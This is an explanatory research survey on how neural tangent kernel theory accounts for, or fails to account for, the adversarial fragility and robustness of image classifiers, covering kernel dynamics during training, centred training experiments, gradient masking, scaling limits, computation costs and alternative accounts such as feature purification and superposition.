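The two results about fitting noise differ because their training inputs are spaced differently. In a fixed dimension, more data puts more noisy training inputs within reach of a small attack. When there are fewer examples than dimensions and the inputs are nearly perpendicular, they are all about √2 times their length apart. None is within reach of a small attack, so a model can fit the noise without steep spikes between neighbours. Whether it does so depends on the kernel, as the random-features result shows.

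### Does leaving the kernel regime solve the problem?

For a network to fall outside Wang's theorem, training has to change the directions or relative sizes of its weights. Multiplying all the hidden weights of a two-layer ReLU network by the same positive number doesn't change the sign of its output, so the theorem also covers every scaled copy of a lazy network, however far its weights are from their starting values.

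Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, found that training can lead to fragile networks even then. In the two-layer ReLU networks they analyse, each hidden unit's weight vector has become a weighted sum of training inputs, with nothing left of its random starting value. Consider the direction

u = Σ_i y_i x_i

which adds up the training inputs with label +1 and subtracts those with label −1. If the inputs are close enough to perpendicular, moving against u lowers the weighted sum of every hidden unit that pushes the output up, and raises it for every unit that pushes the output down. One direction therefore works against the whole network.

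If n training inputs contribute about equally, subtracting u/n from an input with label +1 has an effect comparable to that input's own contribution. Since u is about √n times as long as a single input, this step is roughly 1/√n of the input's length, or 10% for 100 examples. The weakness isn't inevitable given the data, because if the inputs are √2 times their length apart, a classifier that assigns each point to its nearest training input would withstand changes of about 70% of an input's length.

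For Dohmatob and Bietti's quadratic target, a fully trained network, which learns its own features, is as robust as a linearised one when the target's matrix B is a multiple of the identity. The two networks then have the same error and the same average squared slope at every width. If the target depends on only a few directions, the fully trained network needs only one unit per direction to learn it exactly, but it then has the target's full slope.

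## What happens to robustness when the kernel changes during training?

Networks of ordinary size, trained with ordinary learning rates, leave the kernel regime almost immediately. Researchers can still compute the empirical NTK at any epoch, freeze it and test how robust a classifier built on it is. Under PGD attacks, a classifier built on the kernel from the end of ordinary training is much more robust than the trained network itself.

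### A fast phase and a slow phase

To see how far a kernel has moved, one can compare its Gram matrices K₁ and K₂ at two times, computed on the same pictures. The kernel distance is

S(K₁, K₂) = 1 − Tr(K₁ᵀK₂) / (‖K₁‖ ‖K₂‖)

The trace is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two matrices, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so the distance is one minus a cosine similarity. The distance between a kernel and the same kernel with every entry doubled is 0, because only the relative sizes of the entries matter. The earlier two-picture Gram matrix, with 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, is at a distance of 0.11 from a kernel in which the two pictures have zero similarity.

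In *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020), Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues tracked this distance in a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The kernel changed very fast for the first two or three epochs, then slowly and at a roughly constant rate. The pattern was the same with a constant learning rate, so cuts in the learning rate don't explain the slowdown.

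They also tested whether the early change in the kernel is useful. They trained the network normally up to some epoch, replaced it with its first-order Taylor expansion in the parameters at that point, and then trained only this linear model. Linearising after three or four epochs gave an error at least three times lower than linearising at the start. Linearising after 30 to 90 epochs matched the performance of a network trained normally for all 200. Late training thus resembles the kernel regime, but with a kernel learned from the data.

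The kernel can start changing again after it settles. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. The kernel changed little between epochs 10 and 100, then sharply after the first cut. Experiments that stop at epoch 100 miss this third phase.

### Training on an inherited kernel

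Loo and colleagues wanted to know how much robustness comes from the kernel alone. They used a method called centred training, on a ResNet-18 with a budget of 4/255 per pixel:

1. Train the network normally for t epochs, on clean or attacked pictures. Call its parameters w_t.
2. Replace the network with its linear expansion, f(x; w_t) + (w − w_t) · ∇_w f(x; w_t). From here on the kernel is constant.
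3. Delete the first term. The output is now (w − w_t) · ∇_w f(x; w_t), which is zero for every picture when w = w_t.
4. Train w for another 100 epochs.

After step 3, the classifier has lost everything the network had learned about the labels, except what the kernel retains. Without step 3, the procedure is linearised training, which adds a correction to the old output. Loo and colleagues also froze the running averages the network uses to normalise its activations (the batch-normalisation statistics), because changing them would change the kernel.

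The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs.

| Source of the kernel | Step 4 on clean pictures | Step 4 on attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 34.11% / 0.00% | 10.46% / 6.27% |
| Network after 100 epochs of standard training | 85.06% / 41.41% | 84.85% / 76.15% |
| Network after 100 epochs of adversarial training | 79.65% / 55.46% | 81.23% / 57.50% |

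The networks themselves did worse under attack. The adversarially trained one had a robust accuracy of 51.77%, and the one with standard training had almost none against PGD. A classifier using only the standard network's kernel reached 41.41%, with no attacked pictures used at any stage of training. That figure is imprecise, at ±9.75 points over the three runs, but it is far from zero.

The ranking was the same in the other settings. On CIFAR-100, centred training on clean pictures gave a robust accuracy of 14.16% with the standard kernel and 27.35% with the adversarial one, compared with 24.42% for the adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the figures were 32.29%, 49.15% and 35.80%, in the same order.

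The kernel's robustness rose during standard training and levelled off as the kernel changed more slowly, but it peaked early during adversarial training. There, the kernel from epoch 10 gave 62.09% on CIFAR-10, nearly seven percentage points more than the one from epoch 100.

The highest number in the table, 76.15%, comes from adversarial training on top of the frozen standard kernel. Loo and colleagues say they have no clear explanation, but they speculate that learning the features first and fitting the attacked pictures afterwards may be more stable than doing both at once. The result is also hard to reconcile with Fu and Wang's model, in which adversarial training with a fixed kernel eventually reaches the same solution as ordinary training. Here the two methods were 35 points apart after 100 epochs. Either training was still far from its end point, or the model's simplifications fail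 for this network.

### Why the network doesn't share its kernel's robustness

A network's output is the sum of all the changes that training has made to it, and each change depends on the kernel at that moment. For small steps,

f_T(x) = f_0(x) − η · Σ_t Θ_t(x, X) g_t

where g_t lists the derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs on the training pictures. These derivatives are large while the predictions are poor and shrink as they improve. If the network fits most of its labels in the first ten epochs, then the kernels of those epochs have built most of its function. A better kernel at epoch 50 has little left to fit, and nothing removes what the earlier kernels put there.

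The measurements are consistent with this. Loo and colleagues found that by epoch 30 the correction added by linearised training was very small compared with the old output. Linearised classifiers built on standard training also had little robust accuracy, even though they have exactly the same kernel as the centred ones. The two differ only in the old output, so the fragility must come from that output.

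They also measured how well adversarial examples made with other classifiers transfer to the fully trained network. Their score is the drop in accuracy these examples cause, divided by the drop caused by examples made with the network itself. If clean accuracy is 95%, and it falls to 38% on the transferred examples and 0% on the network's own, the score is 57/95 = 0.6. Examples made with the centred classifiers transferred much less well than those made with ordinary or linearised networks. For standard training, transfer rose sharply over roughly the first 15 epochs and then slowly declined, which suggests that the finished network's weaknesses resemble those of some early kernels more than those of the last one.

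Adversarial examples made with the initial kernel did not transfer at all. An attack computed before training worked on the wide two-layer networks of Tsilivis and Kempe, but this result suggests it would fail on a ResNet-18.

### What adversarial training does to the kernel

Tsilivis and Kempe tracked the empirical NTK of a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a smaller one on MNIST for 200 epochs, with a constant learning rate. For adversarial training they used 20 steps of PGD, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST. They computed the kernel on a single batch of images, which adversarial training perturbs again at every step.

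Under both standard and adversarial training, the kernel rotated quickly at first and then more slowly. With adversarial training it rotated further, but after a few epochs its direction and size almost stopped changing. With standard training it kept growing until its norm was orders of magnitude larger. Tsilivis and Kempe suggest that a robust network should rate two pictures as similar less readily. But kernel size alone can't explain robustness, at least in the closed-form solution. Multiplying every kernel value by 100 doesn't change the fully trained prediction, because the factor cancels between Θ(x, X) and Θ(X, X)⁻¹.

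The shape of the spectrum may matter more. Tsilivis and Kempe measured how much of the sum of squared eigenvalues comes from the 20 largest. Adversarial training raised this share well above its level under standard training and kept it there. Because the leading features of the fixed kernels they had studied tended to be robust, they infer that adversarial training makes the network depend more on robust features. That is plausible, but they did not attack the trained kernels' features individually, so they haven't shown that the leading features are still the robust ones after the kernel has rotated.

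Loo and colleagues seem to report the opposite, that adversarial training spreads the kernel over more directions. Their measure is the effective rank,

exp(−Σ p_i log p_i), with p_i = λ_i / Σ_j λ_j

which is 1 if a single eigenvalue dominates and equals the number of pictures if all the eigenvalues are the same. The two findings are compatible, because squaring the eigenvalues all but hides a long tail of small ones. Take 500 pictures. A kernel with 40 equal eigenvalues and no others has an effective rank of 40, and its top 20 account for 50% of the squares. A kernel with 20 eigenvalues of 1 and 480 of 0.05 has an effective rank of about 225, yet its top 20 account for 94%. The second kernel is both more concentrated and more spread out, depending on the measure.

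Effective rank doesn't seem to track robustness. Li and colleagues also found higher effective rank in robust networks during the first 100 epochs, but after the learning rate fell, standard, PGD and one-step FGSM training all ended with similar values.

Training on attacked pictures is evidently not enough to produce the kernel of a robust network. Networks trained with FGSM see attacked pictures but can suddenly lose their robustness to stronger attacks, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. On MNIST, Tsilivis and Kempe found that FGSM training brought the share of the leading eigenvalues below its level under standard training. Li and colleagues used attacked pictures to measure how closely the kernel for each class matched the labels of every class. By this measure, the FGSM-trained network resembled the ordinary one, while the two more robust networks shared a different pattern.

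The papers differ on when the kernels of standard and adversarial training separate. Loo and colleagues report that adversarial training converges to a distinct kernel within about the first 30 epochs. Li and colleagues report that all the methods they tried first reach the same kernel and diverge only after the learning rate falls. Part of the disagreement may be about how large a difference counts as separation. When Loo and colleagues switched a network from clean to attacked pictures at epoch 50, its kernel changed, but only a little compared with the first few epochs.

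### Early in the spectrum and early in training

These results appear to contradict the finding that a network with a fixed kernel tends to learn its robust features first. In a ResNet-18, the kernels from the start of training are fragile, and robustness appears later.

Both can be true because an "early" feature is one near the top of a kernel's spectrum, while an "early" kernel is one taken from the first epochs of training. Centred training runs for 100 epochs, which is long enough to fit features far down the kernel's spectrum. The initial kernel can therefore have a robust accuracy of 0% even if its first few features are robust.

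The earlier linear example can show both effects at once. Its inputs were x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = 0.05·z₂, and the label was the sign of 0.8·z₁ + 0.4·z₂. Now add a third input, x₃ = 0.5·z₂, which carries the same information as x₂ but is ten times as large. Suppose the early kernel ignores it:

- early kernel: x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′
- later kernel: x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′ + x₃x₃′

Both kernels learn z₁ first. The early kernel can then learn z₂ only through x₂, which requires a weight of 8. The later kernel learns it almost entirely through x₃, with a weight of about 0.8. The table assumes that an attacker can move the input by a total distance of 0.1.

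| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Either kernel, stopped once it has learned z₁ | 85% | 81% |
| Early kernel, trained to the end | 100% | 37% |
| Later kernel, trained to the end | 100% | 90% |

Stopping early protects the model under the early kernel but lowers both clean and robust accuracy under the later one. If a network has fitted all the training data with the early kernel before the later one appears, its robust accuracy stays at 37%, because no error remains to push it towards x₃. A new model trained from zero on the later kernel would reach 90%. Centred training also starts from zero in this way.

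So the claim that early learning is safe holds, at best, for the leading features of a given kernel, not for the first epochs of a network whose kernel is still changing. During those epochs, the network may fit robust and fragile features together. The available experiments can't separate the two, since neither Loo and colleagues nor Tsilivis and Kempe measured the robustness of single features in a changing kernel.

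Fragile early learning need not be permanent either, if later training favors replacing it. Li and colleagues trained networks on clean images first and switched to adversarial training partway through. They used a variant that avoids robust overfitting, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The robust accuracies below were measured with AutoAttack.

| Epochs on clean pictures, out of 200 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time (seconds) |
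|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.93% | 50.50% | 18,000 |
| 100 | 81.23% | 49.02% | 11,500 |
| 140 | 81.43% | 47.20% | 8,900 |
| 160 | 78.27% | 43.22% | 7,600 |

Training on clean pictures for half the run lowered robust accuracy by only about 1.5 points. The kernel could change again after the switch, whereas in centred training it is frozen. Tsilivis and Kempe tried an intermediate approach, linearising an adversarially trained network after 0, 25 or 50 epochs and then continuing adversarial training on the linear model. Training didn't collapse, but it seemed to stagnate, and linearising earlier led to a larger gap between clean and robust accuracy.

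### Could hidden gradients explain the numbers?

If a model's gradient is misleading, PGD fails and the model looks robust when it isn't. This problem is called gradient masking. Loo and colleagues acknowledge that PGD was designed for ordinary networks and is unproven against centred and linearised ones.

In a ReLU network, ∇_w f(x) jumps whenever a change to the picture switches a unit on or off. A centred classifier's output is a weighted sum of the entries of ∇_w f(x), so it jumps too, unlike an ordinary network's output. This is a concern because standard software computes the pixel gradient with the current set of active units and leaves out the jumps.

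The two-layer kernel (½ − θ/2π) · x·x′ gives an idea of the size of the error. As x turns away from a training picture x′, their similarity falls for two reasons: x·x′ gets smaller, and so does the bracket, because fewer units are active on both pictures. The software's gradient captures only the first. For two pictures of equal length at an angle of 30°, it misses about 40% of the true slope. The share could be very different in a ResNet-18, but PGD against a centred classifier is working with an incomplete gradient. (The kernel attack of Tsilivis and Kempe avoids the problem, because it differentiates the whole formula.)

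One of the paper's control experiments is also suspicious. Loo and colleagues took the adversarially trained network from epoch 10 and subtracted its output as before, but trained the full nonlinear network instead of its linear expansion, with a very small learning rate. The kernel moved by a distance of only 0.014, and clean accuracy was about the same, at 82.11% compared with 81.73% for the linear expansion. Robust accuracy, however, was 44.99% instead of 62.09%. They conclude that the kernel must be frozen for the full benefit, but the same gap would appear if the two models were about equally fragile and PGD worked properly only on the nonlinear one.

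Important changes can occur even when the kernel distance is small, which weakens this suspicion. When Loo and colleagues let the batch-normalisation statistics vary during centred training, the kernel moved by only 0.0012, yet clean accuracy fell to 30.80%. Masking would also have to affect some kernels much more than others, because adversarial training, which can teach a model to defeat the specific attack used in training, added 35 points on the standard kernel but only two on the adversarial one.

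The weak transfer from centred classifiers is ambiguous for the same reason. These classifiers may use different features from the finished network, or PGD may have failed to find good adversarial examples for them. Attacking the centred classifiers with examples made on ordinary networks is the more informative test.

Gradient masking can greatly inflate robust accuracy. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes fully differentiable models that score about 80–90% under a standard PGD attack but that other attacks can break completely. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) explains how to check for masking. If a model is robust, a stronger attack should not reduce its accuracy much. Attacks that use only the model's outputs also help, because they don't depend on gradients. And if an attack is allowed to change images enough to turn them all plain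 grey, a model that still classifies images correctly under that attack must have masked gradients.

The follow-up by Li and colleagues shows how accuracy falls under stronger attacks when gradients aren't masked, though only for ordinary networks. Their network with no clean epochs scored 55.17% under 20 steps of PGD, 54.82% under 100 steps and 50.50% under AutoAttack. A drop of that size would leave the classifier trained adversarially on the frozen standard kernel at about 71%, still far above the adversarially trained network's 51.77%. If the classifier's gradients are masked, its accuracy could drop much further.

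## How much do infinite-width results say about the networks people use?

Most of the theorems and closed-form attacks so far assume very wide networks with a fixed kernel. But whether the kernel stays fixed also depends on how the network's designer scales the weights and learning rate as the width grows. Even where a fixed kernel is a fair approximation, computing it is practical only for small image classifiers.

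### The scaling decides whether the kernel moves

Take a network with one hidden layer of m units, and write the factor in front of the sum as α:

f(x) = α · Σ_j a_j σ(u_j · x)

All the weights start as independent random numbers of size about 1, and each a_j is equally likely to be positive or negative. NTK theory uses α = 1/√m, while α = 1/m leads to the mean-field limit. In both cases the output's sensitivity to one weight is about α, and training has to change the output by about 1. If roughly m weights each move by Δ in a helpful direction, the output changes by mαΔ, so Δ has to be about 1/(mα).

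| | α = 1/√m | α = 1/m |
|---|---|---|
| Output before training | about 1 | about 1/√m |
| Kernel before training | about 1 | about 1/m |
| Learning rate needed | about 1 | about m |
| Movement of each weight | about 1/√m | about 1 |
| Relative change in the kernel | at most about 1/√m | about 1 |

With 10,000 units, a typical weight moves by 1% of its starting size under the NTK scaling and by about 100% under the mean-field scaling. In the infinite-width limit, the kernel stays fixed during training only under the NTK scaling.

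*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* gives a general test. With squared loss, a model trains lazily if

(distance of the initial output from the target) × (size of the second derivative) / (size of the first derivative)²

is much smaller than 1, where the derivatives are with respect to the parameters. For the two-layer network, this number is at most of order 1/√m + 1/(mα). With 10,000 units, that is about 0.02 under the NTK scaling and about 1 under the mean-field scaling. Width doesn't appear in the general test, so a narrow network can also be lazy. If its initial output is zero, multiplying the output by 1,000 makes the parameters move about 1,000 times less.

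Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extended the analysis to deeper networks. They considered every way of scaling the weights, their initial values and the learning rate as powers of the width. If training is stable and changes the function, the infinite-width limit either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. The default scaling in the software library PyTorch gives a fixed kernel, because the learning rate has to shrink like 1/width to keep the outputs finite. Yang and Hu proposed a modified scaling, μP, with which networks learn features at any width.

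Their proof of this dichotomy covers fully connected networks with smooth activation functions, trained for a number of steps that doesn't grow with the width. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) extends the μP theory to transformers, the architecture behind language models, and to the Adam optimiser. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, 2025) challenges the conclusion that hidden activations stop changing in infinitely wide lazy networks.

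The choice of scaling matters for adversarial examples because much of the proven fragility of lazy networks comes from the random function they compute before training. Yang and Hu prove that in any limit that learns features, the initial output is zero for every input. A vulnerability theorem that relies on the initial function therefore doesn't apply to these limits, although the learned function may still change sharply with small changes to the input.

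A fixed kernel also makes pretraining useless in the infinite-width limit, because pretraining leaves the network's random initial features essentially unchanged. Such a theory can't explain how a network might carry robust features from one task to another.

### How accurate are fixed kernels?

A fixed kernel is a better model of a trained network if it classifies about as well as the network does. In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) worked out how to compute the exact NTK of convolutional networks. They compared it on CIFAR-10 with finite networks of 1,024 channels per layer, without data augmentation or batch normalisation. The table gives their results for networks that average over all image positions before the output.

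| Depth | Finite network | Infinite-width NTK |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63.81% | 70.47% |
| 4 | 80.93% | 75.93% |
| 6 | 83.75% | 76.73% |
| 11 | 82.92% | 77.43% |
| 21 | 83.30% | 77.08% |

The kernel was better at depth 3 and about six points worse from depth 6 onwards. Without the averaging step, the finite network improved from 59.97% at depth 3 to 75.57% at depth 21, while the kernel stayed between 64% and 66%.

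Other fixed kernels later did much better. *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) reached 89% with a new pooling operation and mirrored copies of the pictures. *Neural Kernels Without Tangents* (2020) reached 90%, while the corresponding trained network reached 93%, or 96% with more augmentation. Neither of these kernels is an NTK. The 89% kernel describes an infinitely wide network in which only the last layer is trained. Adlam, Lee and colleagues raised the record to 91.2% in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (2023) by expanding the training set twentyfold with altered copies.

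Kernels that adapt to the data come closer than fixed kernels to the accuracy of ordinary networks. In *Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines*, Milsom, Anson and Aitchison (2024) reached 94.5%, compared with about 95% for similar ResNets. Their model learns a Gram matrix for each layer instead of weights. Its accuracy suggests that fixed kernels fall short because they can't adapt their representation.

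Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, disagrees, arguing that an infinitely wide NTK model can imitate feature learning by selecting from its infinite supply of frozen features. In his experiments, ordinary networks outperformed NTKs even when he prevented the networks from learning features. He attributes at least part of the gap to the optimiser and reports that an infinite-width limit based on Adam closes the gap.

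Linearised finite networks can make fixed features look even worse. *On Lazy Training* reports 61.7% test accuracy for a linearised VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, and 89.7% for the ordinary version. But the linearised network classified only 61.0% of its training data correctly, so part of the gap reflects slow optimisation. Arora and colleagues warn that replacing the exact kernel with the gradients of a finite random network can lower accuracy by 5% when distinguishing aeroplanes from cars, the task that Tsilivis and Kempe used.

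The amount of training data also matters. In *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (2019), an NTK reached 36.57% accuracy with 320 CIFAR-10 training images, compared with 33.15% for a ResNet-34, but the ResNet could do better than the NTK with 1,280. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) found that infinitely wide networks that learn features beat lazy ones on two CIFAR-10 classes, except in a small range of sample sizes. Small experiments can therefore make a fixed kernel look like a better model of practical networks than it is.

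All these figures are for clean images. A kernel with 77% accuracy probably lacks useful features that a network with 95% accuracy has, but we can't tell from the gap whether the missing features are robust. Two classifiers with the same accuracy can also be vulnerable to different perturbations.

### What linearised networks get right

Even if a linearised network is less accurate than the original, it may still show which tasks will be hard for the original to learn. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, tested this by giving CIFAR-10 pictures artificial labels. They labelled each picture +1 or −1 according to the sign of its entry in one eigenvector of a network's initial NTK, then trained the network and its linearised version on these labels.

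Both models became less accurate as the eigenvalue shrank. The network also needed more training steps, and its weights moved further. The fixed kernel had therefore ranked the tasks correctly by difficulty, but the linearised models did much better than the networks on them. In other tasks, the label depended on which side of a plane in pixel space a picture lay. The kernel again predicted which planes would be easiest for a convolutional network to learn, but here the networks did much better than their linearised versions.

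The kernel's movement towards the labels helps to explain this. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured the alignment between a kernel and a labelling f as

the average over pairs of pictures of f(x) · Θ(x, x′) · f(x′)

which is large if the kernel rates pictures with the same label as similar. When they trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on the 500th eigenvector, its kernel's alignment with that pattern grew far more than with any other. The relative alignment of the other patterns hardly changed.

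This rotation speeds up training but can hurt accuracy on new pictures. In one experiment, a ResNet-18 was trained on the 400th eigenvector, and linear models were then built on its initial and final kernels. The model with the final kernel fitted the training labels much faster than the one with the initial kernel but had much lower test accuracy. On ordinary labels, by contrast, the rotation greatly improved test accuracy for some networks.

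Claims about the order in which networks learn features are therefore better supported than claims about how much a finished network relies on each one. Even the evidence on order is indirect, because Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues compared separate tasks rather than features learned during a single run. The kernel can also rotate towards a pattern in the labels, which makes that pattern easier to learn. This mechanism doesn't favour robust patterns, so it could speed up the learning of fragile ones too.

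### Why feature studies stay small

The Gram matrix of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures has 2.5 billion entries. In double precision, at 8 bytes each, they take up 20 GB, or 10 GB if the software stores only one of each pair of mirrored entries. Solving for the kernel predictor with a standard method takes about n³/3 operations, where n is the number of pictures, or about 4 × 10¹³ here. This would take about four seconds on an A100, a common data-centre chip, running at the full speed Milsom and colleagues quote, 9.7 trillion double-precision operations per second. Finding all the eigenvectors takes longer, but the computation also grows with the cube of n. Doubling the number of pictures therefore multiplies the computation by eight for both tasks, and the memory by four.

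For CIFAR-10, filling the kernel matrix is harder than inverting it. Adlam and colleagues report that filling it takes less than a minute on one graphics processor (GPU) with a simple Gaussian kernel, but around 300 GPU hours with a good convolutional kernel. The convolutional kernel compares every position in one picture with every position in the other. For 32-by-32-pixel pictures, that means about a million comparisons per layer for each pair.

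ImageNet has about 1.2 million training pictures, usually shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. That gives 576 times as many pairs of pictures as CIFAR-10, and each pair takes about 2,400 times as many comparisons, so the same kernel would need more than a million times the computation. Storing the matrix alone would take 11.5 TB. Adlam and colleagues did compute a kernel for five million small pictures, which took up about 100 TB spread over many machines. Their best accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, whose pictures are 64 by 64 pixels, was 44.7%.

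Attacks require more computing time. If the 300 hours cover every pair among CIFAR-10's 60,000 training and test pictures, one pair takes about 0.6 milliseconds. Comparing a test picture with all the training pictures then takes 30 seconds, and PGD has to repeat this at every step. Twenty steps on 10,000 test pictures would take about 1,700 GPU hours, not including the time to compute the derivatives.

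The empirical NTK of a ten-class network is larger still, because each pair of pictures has a value for every pair of outputs. For 50,000 pictures, the full table would take 2 TB. This is why Loo and colleagues used 500 pictures and one output to draw their eigenvectors. Tsilivis and Kempe used 10,000 pictures for their features. A Gram matrix for that many pictures takes 0.8 GB, and inverting it takes 1/125 of the computation needed for 50,000.

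Small studies especially limit what researchers can conclude about fragile features. The formula for an NTK feature divides by its eigenvalue, so rounding errors most affect the features with the smallest eigenvalues. Adlam and colleagues note that neural kernels are extremely sensitive to such errors, and that lower precision seems to reduce accuracy. They also tried four approximations that need less computation, and on 1.6 million pictures all four were less accurate than solving the full system. Some keep only a limited number of directions and can discard the small-eigenvalue end of the spectrum, where Tsilivis and Kempe would expect to find many useful non-robust features.

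### Transformers and language models

The NTK is defined for any network with parameter gradients, including a transformer. In large models, the kernel is most likely to stay nearly fixed during fine-tuning, when a pretrained model trains briefly on a new task, because the parameters start close to a good solution and may not need to move far.

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022), by Malladi and colleagues, extended NTK theory to this case. They also compared the kernel of full fine-tuning with that of LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices, and bounded the difference between the two. Three more recent papers continue this work:

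- *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights, which makes fine-tuning behave like regression with a fixed NTK.
- *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) claims a proof that the NTK of a pretrained transformer stays stable during training if the network is wide enough.
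- *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the kernel grows during fine-tuning but barely changes direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99.

A similarity of 0.99 is a kernel distance of 0.01, which may still matter, since accuracy collapsed alongside a much smaller kernel change in one of Loo and colleagues' experiments. We also learn little from fine-tuning results about how the pretrained kernel arose. That kernel contains everything the model learned in pretraining, so it is more like the kernel of a ResNet late in training than the random kernel of an infinitely wide network.

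None of this work tests whether the kernel predicts adversarial examples. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) comes closer, but it studies attackers who tamper with the training data. It uses the NTK to measure how a poisoned example changes the model's updates, which doesn't show how a trained model responds to a slightly altered input.

Text poses a further problem because an attacker can't change a word slightly, as they could change a pixel by 8/255. The kernel's gradient can describe small changes to the vectors that represent words, but the changed vectors may not correspond to any real text. Vision transformers avoid this problem because they take images as input, but the direct tests of NTK features against test-time attacks seem to come from small fully connected and convolutional models. Theory is at an early stage even for these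 models. In April 2026, Hou and colleagues described the robustness of overfitted NTK models under standard training as "largely unexplored".

### Feature purification

If a fixed kernel can't explain feature learning, learned features may be a better starting point for explaining adversarial examples. In *Feature Purification* (2020), Allen-Zhu and Li argue that ordinary training leaves small mixtures of many unrelated patterns in a network's hidden weights. These mixtures hardly affect the network's output on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can exploit them. Adversarial training removes them and leaves the main features in place.

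Suppose a hidden unit should detect one pattern, with strength 1, but its weights also contain 1,000 other patterns, all perpendicular, at strength 0.05 each. An ordinary picture contains perhaps ten of these, with random signs, so they typically change the unit's output by only 0.05 · √10 ≈ 0.16. An attacker can change the picture along all the patterns at once. The weight vector has length √(1 + 1,000 · 0.05²) ≈ 1.87, so a step of length 0.5 in its direction changes the output by about 0.94, compared with 0.5 if the weights contained only the intended pattern.

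According to this account, adversarial training has to change the hidden features. With a fixed kernel, training can only combine the existing features differently, and in Fu and Wang's model even that difference eventually disappears. Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that, for the task they study, no predictor based on the NTK can withstand attacks that an adversarially trained network withstands.

Loo and colleagues got their most robust classifier by adversarial training on the frozen kernel of an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, even though its features could no longer change. If that result survives stronger attacks, ordinary training already produces features good enough for a robust classifier, and purification isn't always necessary. The result could support the kernel account, but not for the initial kernel, because this kernel had changed during training before it was frozen.

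### The average gradient outer product

*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) proposes that networks learn features by giving more weight to the input directions that most affect their output. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) measures this effect:

M = the average over training inputs of ∇_x f(x) ∇_x f(x)ᵀ

If an attacker adds the same small perturbation δ to every input, the mean squared change in the output is, to first order, δᵀMδ. The attacker's best single direction is therefore the leading eigenvector of M. By this account, feature learning strengthens the directions to which the output is already most sensitive, while a fixed kernel keeps their weighting unchanged during training.

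The earlier linear example, in which x₂ varies 20 times less than x₁, shows that this reweighting could help or hurt robustness. When the model has nearly finished learning x₁, its weights are about 0.76 and 0.06. The diagonal entries of M are the squares of the weights, so they favour x₁ by a factor of about 160. By the end of training the weights are 0.8 and 8, and the entries favour the fragile x₂ by a factor of 100. The effect on robustness depends on when the reweighting happens, which the AGOP alone doesn't determine.

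Defenders of the kernel view can reply that AGOP works with kernels too. *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy, 2024) describes an algorithm that fits a predictor, reweights the data using the predictor's AGOP, and repeats. With a kernel predictor, each round uses a fixed kernel, so researchers could split the final prediction into features and attack each one. The 2022 paper reports state-of-the-art results for this method on more than 150 tabular-data tasks. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) lists newer uses, including monitoring and steering AI models. These results support AGOP as a way to learn features, but they don't show that it explains adversarial examples.

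### Superposition

A layer with h neurons can give at most h features their own perpendicular directions. With superposition there are more features than that, so their directions have to overlap. For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120° apart. Reading off the first feature then gives

x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the true strengths of the features. If only one feature is usually present, the overlap does little harm. But an attacker can lower x₁ slightly and raise the other two at the same time. For the same total change in feature strengths, this is 22% more effective than attacking a feature that doesn't overlap with others. If N features spread evenly over h dimensions, the attack becomes √(N/h) times as effective.

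*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that the adversarial vulnerability of small artificial networks closely followed the number of features per dimension. The paper did not firmly extend this finding to adversarial examples in practice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, by Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis, makes the stronger claim that superposition may be a major cause of adversarial examples, or even the main one. In their toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) studies the link using toy models and public datasets.

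This account predicts that a network becomes more robust if it gains neurons while the number of features stays the same. A fixed infinite-width kernel gives no such prediction, because it doesn't depend on the number of neurons.

In Tsilivis and Kempe's transfer experiment, the networks that classified cars and aeroplanes had up to 10,000 hidden units, more than three times the number of pixel values in each image, but attacks computed from the kernel still reduced their accuracy to 0%. So adversarial examples don't seem to require a shortage of neurons, at least in lazy networks. This doesn't rule out superposition, since a network with plenty of neurons can still mix many features in each neuron.

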